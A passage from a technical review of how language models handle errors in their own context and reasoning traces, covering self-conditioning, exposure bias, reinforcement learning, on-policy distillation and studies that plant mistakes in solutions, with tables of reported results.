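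Sinha's group found that the thinking models' traces did not refer to earlier replies. A model that ignores those replies has to add up all the words from the beginning. If the previous total was false, the model would return to the true one, and the group's definition of turn accuracy would count that as a mistake. The stable scores therefore make sense only if the models did use the last total or the scoring also accepted the true one. If the models started again each time, the experiment shows that they can ignore a flawed prefix but doesn't show whether they can continue one well.

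The experiment also tests reasoning across turns rather than within a single trace. Within a trace, the software deletes nothing, so a false intermediate result stays beside the reasoning that produced it. A model that ignores a wrong number in an old reply may still build on an error it has just made in the same trace.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning models are less robust when the context includes flawed reasoning as well as a wrong answer. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two failed solutions, and asked them to check these before writing a new one. The problems were ones that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points compared with attempts that started from the problem alone. Results with one failed solution varied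 widely:

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | AIME 2024, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The extra length of the prompt is unlikely to be the cause, because correct drafts generally raised accuracy. Qwen3-32B belongs to one of the model families that seemed immune in the running-sum experiment, so thinking does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. The strongest models lost little or no accuracy, but they solved nearly all of these problems anyway, and each competition contributed only 10 to 21 problems.

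Most of the drafts came from other models, but GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, which are supposed to be the text most familiar to it. A majority vote over independent attempts, by contrast, became more accurate.

### Unfamiliar text or text to imitate

Self-conditioning has two possible explanations. One is exposure bias, in which the model's predictions become unreliable because a wrong prefix is unlike the training text. The other is that the model imitates its context through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A history of wrong answers may act as a set of examples, leading the model to correctly predict that more wrong answers will follow.

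A small calculation shows how this could happen without any fault in training. Suppose 95% of texts come from careful writers with an error rate of 1% per step, and 5% from careless writers with a rate of 20%. A reader who has seen ten steps can work out how likely it is that the writer is careless, and therefore how likely the next step is to be wrong:

| Errors in the first ten steps | Chance that the writer is careless | Chance that the next step is wrong |
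|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 79% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% |

A language model trained perfectly on these texts would make the same predictions. In the texts, errors cluster only because some writers are careless, and no error causes another. But when the model samples from its own predictions, planting an error causes it to write more errors afterward.

This explanation fails the third condition for exposure bias, because the harm comes from having learned how flawed text continues. It does share one feature with the exposure bias explanation, which is that training could reduce the harm by pairing a wrong line with a correct next line. An improvement after such training therefore can't tell them apart. Other predictions do differ:

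| | If the problem is unfamiliar text | If the model imitates its context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text in an odd style | Also raises the error rate | Has little effect on the error rate |
| Kind of later error | Any kind | Similar to the earlier errors |
| Larger models | Less affected, because they generalise better | Affected as much or more |
| More training text with uncorrected errors | Helps, by making such prefixes familiar | Hurts, by teaching that errors follow errors |

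The running-sum results fit the imitation explanation better. The planted totals had the same format as correct ones, so the text was not obviously strange, but the largest models were still vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning. Serval's single false count also fits imitation. In the calculation above, one error among a hundred correct steps hardly changes the prediction, because the correct steps are strong evidence that the writer is careful.

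The kind of error models make also suggests that they imitate earlier mistakes. Cheng and colleagues studied this with the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count how many changes turn one solution into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the model was told that the draft was wrong.

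In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found similar copying across conversation turns. They placed wrong answers in the context, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and the models often repeated the wrong answer. Increasing the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. Even a correct program in the context made models less likely to try a different approach, which exposure bias can't explain because correct code is familiar text.

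An earlier answer can also influence a later one when neither contains an obvious mistake. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The models answered without a chain of thought. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured how the probabilities for the second answer changed. The first answer shifted those probabilities, sometimes toward the same answer and sometimes toward the opposite one.

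Armstrong then located the effect inside the models. Removing a single pattern from their internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, while removing a random pattern left most of it. The experiment measures consistency, not accuracy, but it shows that models use their own answers as evidence even when the prefix is normal.

Imitation doesn't explain everything. A model drawing sensible conclusions about the writer should rely less on a draft when clearly told that it is wrong, but Cheng and colleagues found that such warnings did not restore accuracy. Some models recovered when they had identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. The copying therefore seems cruder than the inference in the careless-writer example. The pattern across model sizes is also mixed, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less accuracy from wrong drafts than most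 of the smaller models did.

Imitation is difficult to remove because it is also often useful. A model that relied on nothing in its context would have to work out every earlier result again. When Cheng's group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error in a draft, the model became more accurate when given wrong drafts but benefited less from correct ones.

### Errors within a single trace

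If exposure bias explains failures in long reasoning, mistakes in a model's reasoning trace should lead to further mistakes. Several studies have planted bad reasoning in the trace and measured the effect. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) started models on short, flawed openings to competition problems. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 20 percentage points lower with these openings than without them. The gap narrowed to about 8 points when the model could also draw on other attempts at the same problem while it worked. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), accuracy fell further as the misleading opening grew longer.

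These results show that a flawed opening lowers the chance of a right answer, but not that it raises the per-step error rate. The model may reason correctly from a wrong assumption and get a wrong answer, as with "4 + 6 = 10". A longer flawed opening also gives the model more to undo. Some models do recover. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a single altered step led to a wrong answer in only 27.8% of cases.

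*FoE* (2026), short for "Forest of Errors", groups the errors in a trace into trees. An error goes under an earlier one if it reuses that error's wrong value, assumption or rule; otherwise it starts a new tree. The paper argues that these trees grow as a trace gets longer, partly because many apparent corrections change the wording but keep the wrong value. This plausibly explains how one mistake spreads through a long trace. But because the definition links errors by reuse, a tree can grow through inherited errors alone, even if the model makes no more new mistakes than before.

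A direct test would repeat the running-sum experiment within a single reasoning trace. Researchers could stop a reasoning model partway through a long calculation, change some of its earlier totals and let it continue, with no new message and nothing deleted. They would then check whether each new line follows from the numbers already in the trace, and count any return to the true total separately as a recovery. Comparing correct totals in an unusual style with wrong totals in the usual style would also help to separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of imitating earlier errors.

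## Whether training on a model's own output removes the effect

If long traces fail because a model was never trained to continue its own text, training it to do so should make it fail less often. Reinforcement learning provides a lot of this training, because the model generates every trace it learns from. Qwen3's thinking models were unaffected by errors planted in their earlier replies. This may be because of such training, or because the software had deleted their earlier reasoning. Experiments that change how a model is trained and then test how it continues a flawed prefix provide stronger evidence.

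### How reinforcement learning changes the prefixes

Let $w$ be a reference solution and $\hat{w}$ a trace the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) try to make different averages as large as possible:

$$J_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{w} \sim p_\theta}\big[r(\hat{w})\big], \quad |\hat{w}| \le M$$

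Here $w_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $M$ is the largest number of tokens a trace may have in training. The prefixes in the second case become visible in the updates to the model:

$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{\hat{w} \sim p_\theta}\Big[A(\hat{w})\sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(\hat{w}_t \mid \hat{w}_{<t})\Big]$$

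Here $\nabla$ is the change in the model's parameters that raises a token's probability fastest, and $A$ is the trace's score relative to other attempts at the same problem. SFT makes every reference token more likely after a reference prefix. RL makes the model's own tokens more likely after its own prefixes if the trace scored above average, and less likely if it scored below. MIXER used the same kind of update for sentences.

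Suppose the model writes "23 − 20 = 4" in 5% of its traces. It then corrects the line one time in ten, and otherwise carries on to a wrong answer. Clean solutions don't contain this error, so teacher forcing on them never trains the model on how to continue after it. RL trains on the model's own traces, including those with the error, and over many traces it makes correction more likely, because only the corrected ones among them earn the reward.

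The same updates also make the slip rarer, since "4" leads to a wrong answer far more often than "3" does. A higher score after RL can therefore come from fewer mistakes, better recovery or both. In the formula for deep problems, where long-run success is $c/(c+e)$, halving the error rate $e$ has the same effect as doubling the chance of repair $c$. Researchers have to measure recovery separately to find out whether RL reduces the harm from flawed prefixes.

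### One score for every token

DeepSeek's scoring rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each trace a single score, so in a failed trace it penalises the correct sum "4 + 6 = 10" as much as the false line before it. These misplaced penalties average out over many traces, but longer traces require more of them.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which the model writes "Wait" several times. After the first, at token 54, the model noticed that it had misread the problem. After another, at token 1,273, it used about 700 tokens reopening a step it had already confirmed. Ordinary GRPO would give both the same credit, so it can teach a model to check its work without teaching it when to check.

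### Problems the model never solves

With GRPO, a model learns only from differences in reward between its attempts at a problem. If all 16 traces fail, each trace's reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing about the answer. When a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 traces succeeds is 81%. At a success rate of 1% the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is 1.6%. RL therefore helps least on the hardest problems.

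Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with Sudoku in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. Qwen2.5-3B solved none of the test puzzles, and under RL alone its reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for a correctly formatted answer. On most of the eight tasks in the study, RL alone produced solutions in which the model never backtracked.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on artificial solutions before RL. A search program produced the solutions, and some included wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound position. Accuracy on Sudoku after both stages was:

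| Wrong turns per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Even examples with no wrong turns made RL possible, and examples with five at least doubled the final accuracy. The two scores of zero show how unstable such training can be. Results were best with no wrong turns on an easier pattern puzzle and with one on a number game, so examples of recovery don't help on every task. They seem to help most when the task requires a search that the model would not have started by itself.

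### Traces longer than the training limit

The limit $M$ also means that a model trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens has never had to continue a prefix of 50,000, even one it wrote itself. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu et al., 2026) notes that such a model may learn to stop early, because only traces that finish within the limit earn a reward. If it does continue past the limit, its text tends to become repetitive. According to the paper's review of earlier work, methods for extending reasoning helped up to about three or four times the training length, after which the gains levelled off.

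Stopping early is common, but it isn't exposure bias, because the model never reaches the unfamiliar prefix. Almost all of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's traces ended within 16,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated its training limit at about that length.

Their remedy keeps every prefix short. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning, and starts again from the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds of this, with no further training, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 17 percentage points on a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

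For comparison, the researchers gave the model its full previous answer in each round instead of a summary, and asked it to improve or check that answer. They also trained a version of the model for each method:

| What the model sees in each round | Without further training | After training for the method |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only, one round | 39.8% | – |
| Its full previous answer, to improve | 50.0% | 61.3% |
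| Its full previous answer, to check | 46.7% | 62.1% |
| A summary of earlier reasoning | 56.7% | 66.3% |

The advantage of summaries fits the idea that models do badly with prefixes longer than any in their training. It fits the long-context explanation equally well, because a summary leaves fewer irrelevant tokens to compete for attention. A summary may also remove mistakes. The experiment can't separate these effects, but it shows that a model can use far more reasoning than its training limit if it never has to continue one very long text. The model trained with summaries reached nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens of reasoning in total.

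Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain. On problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row, the model trained with summaries solved nearly 35% within 16 tries of up to 256,000 tokens each. The original model solved 20% with the same summary method.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found something similar during training. Its method, Delethink, has the model reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens and carry only a short piece of text from one chunk to the next. A small model trained this way, with 24,000 tokens in total, did better than one trained on unbroken 24,000-token traces, and 5.5% better than one limited to 8,000 tokens in total. So the model did not need training on long prefixes to benefit from longer reasoning.

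Limiting a model to short responses during training can do damage that ordinary tests miss. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied the token limit in RL on mathematics problems, then tested every model with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on problems like those in training stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem kept rising as the training limit increased. Every model had the same limit in the test, so the difference came from what the models had learned. Models trained with a short limit may be worse at handling long prefixes, or they may simply never have learned to explore several approaches.

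### Teaching correction with artificial mistakes

Writing some mistakes into a model's training text would take less compute than RL and could also prepare the model for its own mistakes. Developers of self-driving cars have done something similar. A driving model trained only on correct driving drifted until the car straddled the lane boundary. Its developers then shifted the camera position at random in the training data and trained the model to steer back.

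Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct their own errors. The models multiplied four-digit numbers and solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles one forced move at a time. The researchers inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions. For example, a solution might contain the false line "9872 + 86380 = 106252", then "Ah! I made a mistake", then the same sum with the correct result, 96252. They left the false line out of the training loss, so the model learned to respond to errors but not to make them.

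The artificial errors were realistic, at least in multiplication. The researchers collected 100 flawed solutions from each model after ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. For each flawed solution, they generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where the real error occurred. In 95 to 99% of the solutions, at least one artificial error matched the real one exactly.

The training still did little for accuracy. It added less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku it added about 10 points for two models and nothing for the third. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and let the newly trained models continue:

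| Model and task | Response | After an artificial error | After a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a real multiplication error, it repeated the wrong result in a quarter of cases. Sampling tokens more randomly did not change the correction rates much.

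The real errors came from another model that had the same starting point but was trained only on correct solutions, so they may differ a little from the tested model's own errors. The Sudoku result is also harder to interpret than the multiplication results, because the researchers didn't check how well the artificial errors matched real ones in Sudoku, as they did in multiplication.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that a model needs practice on its own mistakes, in the places where it makes them. Alternatively, real errors may be harder to correct because they happen on harder steps. Suppose 5% of steps are hard, and a model gets 50% of those right and 99.9% of the easy ones. Artificial errors are placed at random, so 95% of them fall on easy steps, while 96% of the model's real errors fall on hard ones. If the model is as likely to correct a step as to get it right the first time, it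 will correct 97% of artificial errors and 52% of real ones. These rates are close to Qwen2.5's in multiplication, even though the example assumes the model has no difficulty handling flawed prefixes.

This explanation fits Sudoku less well, since checking a move there is much easier than finding one. It still suggests that part of the apparent failure to recover is a lack of skill at the step itself. RL could improve that skill, but the researchers did not train a model with RL for comparison. Their experiment shows that practice on artificial errors is a poor substitute for practice on real ones, but it does not measure how much practice on real errors would help.

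The contrast with Cai's Sudoku results is smaller than it seems, because the two groups trained their models differently. Cai's group used artificial wrong turns to prepare models for RL, which then trained them on their own text, whereas Wu, Kapur and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning.

### Recovery from a distraction

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, directly measured how well 15 reasoning models recover from a distraction inserted into their reasoning. They took problems that a model could solve and cut off its trace anywhere from the beginning to 80% of the way through. They then inserted the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for a different problem, and let the model continue. A model recovers if it returns to the original problem and gets the right answer.

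The table shows how often this happened on mathematics problems that all 15 models solved every time without the distraction:

| Model | Training for reasoning | Average benchmark score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distillation | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distillation | 59.2% | 95.2% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | Distillation, then RL | 54.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Distillation | 81.1% | 87.8% |
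| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distillation | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Distillation, then RL | 55.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Distillation | 54.1% | 81.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 64.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 47.5% | 60.6% |
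| AM-Thinking-32B | Distillation, then RL | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| LIMO-32B | SFT on 817 examples | 67.3% | 29.3% |

Recovery rates had little relation to benchmark scores. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score but nearly the lowest recovery rate. RL did not guarantee recovery either. The five models trained with some RL recovered 71% of the time on average, compared with 77% for the other ten.

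But the models differ in size, starting point and training data, so we can infer little about RL itself from the averages. DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B allow a fairer comparison because both are R1-Qwen-1.5B with further RL training. Recovery was 60.6% for R1-Qwen-1.5B, 88.0% for DeepMath-1.5B and 82.4% for DeepScaleR-1.5B.

Li and Goyal then ran controlled experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The students had similar benchmark scores, but those trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered significantly less often than the others. The weakness had passed from teacher to student even though the traces were correct.

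A trace counted as "correct" if it reached the right answer, so some of these traces may still have contained errors. Li and Goyal suggest that the weakness lies in the teacher's style of reasoning. QwQ's traces, for instance, might return to the question more often than AM-Thinking's do. If so, whether SFT teaches recovery depends on which teacher's text the student copies. A student can also recover more often than its teacher, as OpenThinker3-1.5B did after being distilled from QwQ-32B (95.2% of the time, compared with QwQ's 79.7%).

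To test RL, the researchers took the two students of AM-Thinking at a point where further SFT had stopped helping and continued training them with GRPO. Benchmark scores rose by 5.4 to 7.6% and recovery by 15.3 to 28.9%, which closed the gap with the students of the other teachers. This is good evidence that training on a model's own traces can improve recovery when more teacher-forced training does not. Li and Goyal's explanation is that SFT trains a model only on successful traces, while RL also includes failed ones and rewards the model for recovering.

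However, the distractions did not test recovery from a mistake. A passage about another problem adds no false step to the current one, so the model only has to identify the passage as irrelevant. After "23 − 20 = 4", the model has to detect an error in a line that looks relevant and is in the right place.

Some models also seem to have failed because they lost track of the question. Recovery was lowest when the distraction came at the start of the trace, before the model had restated the problem. When the researchers kept the model's first paragraph in place, every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average. Cutting traces off just after the model's own first error, and comparing recovery before and after RL, would show whether the gain in recovery extends to real mistakes.

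### Reinforcement learning after training on false steps

A harsher test of inheritance is to fine-tune a model on wrong solutions and see whether RL can undo the damage. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, did this with OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems. They inserted six kinds of error into the solutions, such as a wrong sum or a missing step, and recalculated every later line from the wrong value. For example, they taught the model to write "23 − 20 = 4" and then "4 + 6 = 10".

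The study covered 361 versions of the training data, with up to 100% of the solutions corrupted. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right:

| Training before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with false sums | – | 69.3% |
| No fine-tuning | – | 35.0% |

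Fine-tuning on the worst of the corrupted versions reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, yet after RL the model was within 2 percentage points of the one that had learned from correct solutions. Accuracy before RL did not predict accuracy afterwards. The model seems to have needed fine-tuning only to learn the layout of a solution, which it could learn even from eight examples like "655 + 115 = 26".

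On these problems, RL removed a learned habit of writing false steps and building on them. Misra and colleagues did not measure what the model did after a mistake, so RL may have worked by making the model's arithmetic right from the start. The problems were short, with traces of at most 512 tokens, and the base model already solved about 22% of them in one attempt. Luo and colleagues found that RL did not fully repair small models damaged by training on 8,000 long R1 traces, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning.

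### A teacher for the model's own text

On-policy distillation combines practice on the student's own text with feedback on every token. Its loss differs from that of teacher-forced distillation in two ways:

$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{reference}}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

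Here $p_T$ is the teacher and $p_\theta$ is the student. The prefixes now come from the student, and the KL divergence is reversed, so it mainly penalises tokens that have high probability under the student but low probability under the teacher. Unlike RL, this method gives feedback even if every attempt at a problem fails.

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* compared teacher-forced and on-policy distillation on quantised models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. Below three bits, quantisation damages a model so much that it needs retraining, with its full-precision original or a larger model as the teacher. Teacher forcing restored short answers well but left long ones prone to loops. After teacher forcing, one small model ended 70% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems in a repeated phrase, compared with 17% after on-policy distillation and 12% for the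 full-precision model.

Loops could simply mean that the student needed more training, so the researchers gave a second copy of each student the same number of extra steps with teacher forcing. Accuracy on the same mathematics problems was:

| Student | Before extra training | More teacher forcing | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2.79 bits | 10.0% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1.88 bits | 2.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
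| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.79 bits | 20.6% | 23.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.88 bits | 8.4% | 15.8% | 24.2% |

On-policy training also won all 12 comparisons on three other benchmarks. Doubling or tripling the mathematics phase of the teacher-forced training brought essentially no further gain, just as extra laps of expert driving had not improved the kart.

Only the on-policy students also received a reward for correct answers, so the difference between them and the teacher-forced students combines the effect of the prefixes with the effect of RL. The comparison is otherwise close to ideal, and an on-policy run with the teacher's feedback alone would separate the two effects. Severe quantisation also disturbs every prediction the student makes, so ordinary models may have less to gain from training on their own output.

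### Whether the teacher loses its way

*Backtracking When It Strays* argues that on-policy distillation moves exposure bias from the student to the teacher. When the student's text goes wrong, the teacher has to evaluate the next token after a prefix it would not have generated. According to the paper, this reversed exposure bias means the teacher can only discourage the student's tokens and can't provide a better continuation.

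The paper reports two measurements. In the first, the teacher gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. But this happens whenever two models differ, even if the teacher's feedback is perfect. Suppose that after "23 − 20 =" the student gives "3" a probability of 60% and "4" 40%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 5%. Over the tokens the student would write, the average log probability is −0.67 for the student and −1.23 for the teacher. The teacher looks less confident, but its feedback, the log of the ratio of its probability to the student's, is +0.46 for "3" and −2.08 for "4", so it pushes the student toward the correct answer.

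The second measurement is the growing gap between the teacher's predictions in its own text and its predictions in the student's text. Two different correct solutions would also produce this gap, so the gap is not evidence of harm. To detect harm, researchers could have the teacher finish the student's partial traces and measure how often it reaches the right answer as those traces get longer and more flawed.

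The paper also gives a proof that the teacher's predictions become random guesses after a flawed prefix. The proof treats every continuation as having almost no probability relative to the prefix, which amounts to assuming the result. An unlikely prefix can still have a very predictable continuation, such as "10" after "4 + 6 =", even when the 4 came from an earlier mistake.

A more plausible weakness is that the teacher scores such steps well when it should prompt a correction. If the teacher gives "Wait" a higher probability than the student does, the student can learn this from the teacher's full set of probabilities. But if the feedback covers only the tokens the student has generated, a student that never generates "Wait" gets no direct training signal to start.

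The method proposed in the paper, MOTAB, has the teacher write a correction from an earlier point:

1. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher scores each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens.
2. If the score falls below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain, the program looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply.
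3. The teacher continues from just before that step.
4. The training example consists of the student's text, including the flawed part, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's continuation.

The student then learns from these examples by SFT. This resembles the artificial corrections of Wu, Kapur and colleagues, except that the examples contain the student's own mistakes, in the places it made them. It also resembles DAgger, with a model as the expert.

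Averaging over a step can hide a small error. If the teacher gives 19 tokens a probability of 0.9 each and one wrong digit a probability of 0.001, the step scores 0.64. The best base threshold in the paper's experiments was 0.3, so this step would pass.

The paper reports an average gain of about 3% over earlier methods. Most of these were teacher-forced or let the teacher replace some of the student's steps. Against plain on-policy distillation, MOTAB was about level, with a Qwen3-8B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B student:

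| Test | On-policy distillation | MOTAB |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.0% |

Each AIME competition has 30 problems, and the student attempted each problem eight times, so the differences on AIME amount to two or three attempts out of 240. If reversed exposure bias did serious harm, a method designed to avoid it should have outperformed the others by a larger margin. MOTAB's practical advantage is that it needs less memory and computing time.

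One of the paper's smaller experiments is more informative about ordinary exposure bias. The researchers removed the student's flawed text from the training examples but kept the teacher's correction, so the student no longer practised continuing from its own mistakes. With a 4-billion-parameter student, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 32.1% on AIME 2024, from 31.7% to 29.6% on AIME 2025, and from 85.6% to 83.6% on MATH-500. Both versions used SFT, with no reward for correct answers, so this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of flawed prefixes. In this experiment, practising on them raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

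## Whether mistakes in a trace reach the answer

A mistake in a trace lowers the score only if the final answer depends on it. After "23 − 20 = 4", a model may correct the line or carry the mistake into the answer, as in "4 + 6 = 10". It may also leave the line in place and reach the correct answer, 9, another way, such as by adding first (23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9).

Errors compound only if the model carries some of them into the answer. Let $e$ be the chance that a step is wrong and $q$ the share of wrong steps that end in a wrong answer. If each error's fate is independent of the others, LeCun's formula becomes

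$$P(\text{right answer after } n \text{ steps}) = (1-eq)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model that carries every error into the answer succeeds 0.7% of the time over 500 steps. If it carries only 7% of them ($q = 0.07$), it succeeds 70% of the time. A low $q$ therefore lets a model write much longer traces at the same success rate (about 14 times as long in this example), but at 5,000 steps even the second model succeeds only 3% of the time.

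### Errors that the answer does not use

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens with errors that models make themselves. They collected 1,260 traces from five models and split them into about 248,000 steps, most of them single sentences. Gemini models then labelled each step, for example as a plan, a calculation or a comment, and linked it to the earlier steps it relied on. In the cafeteria problem, "3 + 6 = 9" would link to "23 − 20 = 3" and to the sentence about the 6 new apples. Following the links backwards from an answer gives all the steps that support it.

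A Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step was correct, given the steps linked to it. An error counts as unused if it supports no answer, which covers both corrected and bypassed errors. The remaining errors support either a right answer or a wrong one. The table shows the results for AIME 2024 and for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science:

| Model | Reasoning model | AIME: unused | AIME: led to a wrong answer | GPQA: unused | GPQA: led to a wrong answer |
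|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 89.3% | 7.0% | 86.4% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 79.7% | 10.6% | 82.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Yes | 63.9% | 32.8% | 75.2% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 90.0% | 10.0% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 33.7% | 62.7% | 39.0% | 37.7% |

R1 made 215 errors on the 30 AIME problems, or about seven per problem, but only 15 of them led to a wrong answer. Counting the errors in a long trace is therefore a poor way to predict whether its answer will be wrong.

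On GPQA, the reasoning models used a much smaller share of their errors than the other two models. The AIME results are less clear because DeepSeek-V3 left as large a share of its errors unused as R1 did. Each model's AIME percentage is also uncertain because, with only 30 problems, a few long traces full of abandoned attempts could account for most of its errors.

When GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini labelled and linked the steps in R1's AIME traces, the share of errors that went unused hardly changed, at 89.7%. But the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that R1 doesn't use most of its errors therefore seems robust, while the value of $q$ could differ by a factor of six depending on the annotator. The researchers also checked 153 of the steps labelled as errors by hand, and judged 61% to be clear errors, 19% to be partly wrong and 20% not to be errors.

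They also read 30 of the unused errors from the reasoning models. The model had switched to another approach in 12 cases and explicitly corrected the mistake in 10. Three errors depended on an assumption that the model later rejected, two were irrelevant facts, and in the last three the annotation had missed a link.

Explicit corrections helped on average, but models often corrected statements that were already right. The original statements were right 64% of the time, compared with 84% for their replacements.

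A link in these graphs means that a later step logically relies on an earlier one, which is different from being influenced by it. Lee and colleagues tested this in two of the models by hiding a step from the model's attention and measuring how much the model's predictions for later steps changed. The size of the change predicted the links hardly any better than choosing the nearest steps did. An abandoned error could therefore still make later errors more likely, as in self-conditioning, even if the answer doesn't rely on it.

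### Early errors and late errors

An early mistake can affect more steps than a late one, but it also gives the model more chances to recover. Two studies that planted errors in correct solutions differ on which effect matters more.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* altered one step of a solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a model without reasoning training, errors a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors at the halfway point and 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

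Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found the opposite with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They changed either a number or an arithmetic operator, such as plus to minus:

| Kind of error | Steps in the solution | Step with the error | Steps left | Loss of accuracy, in points |
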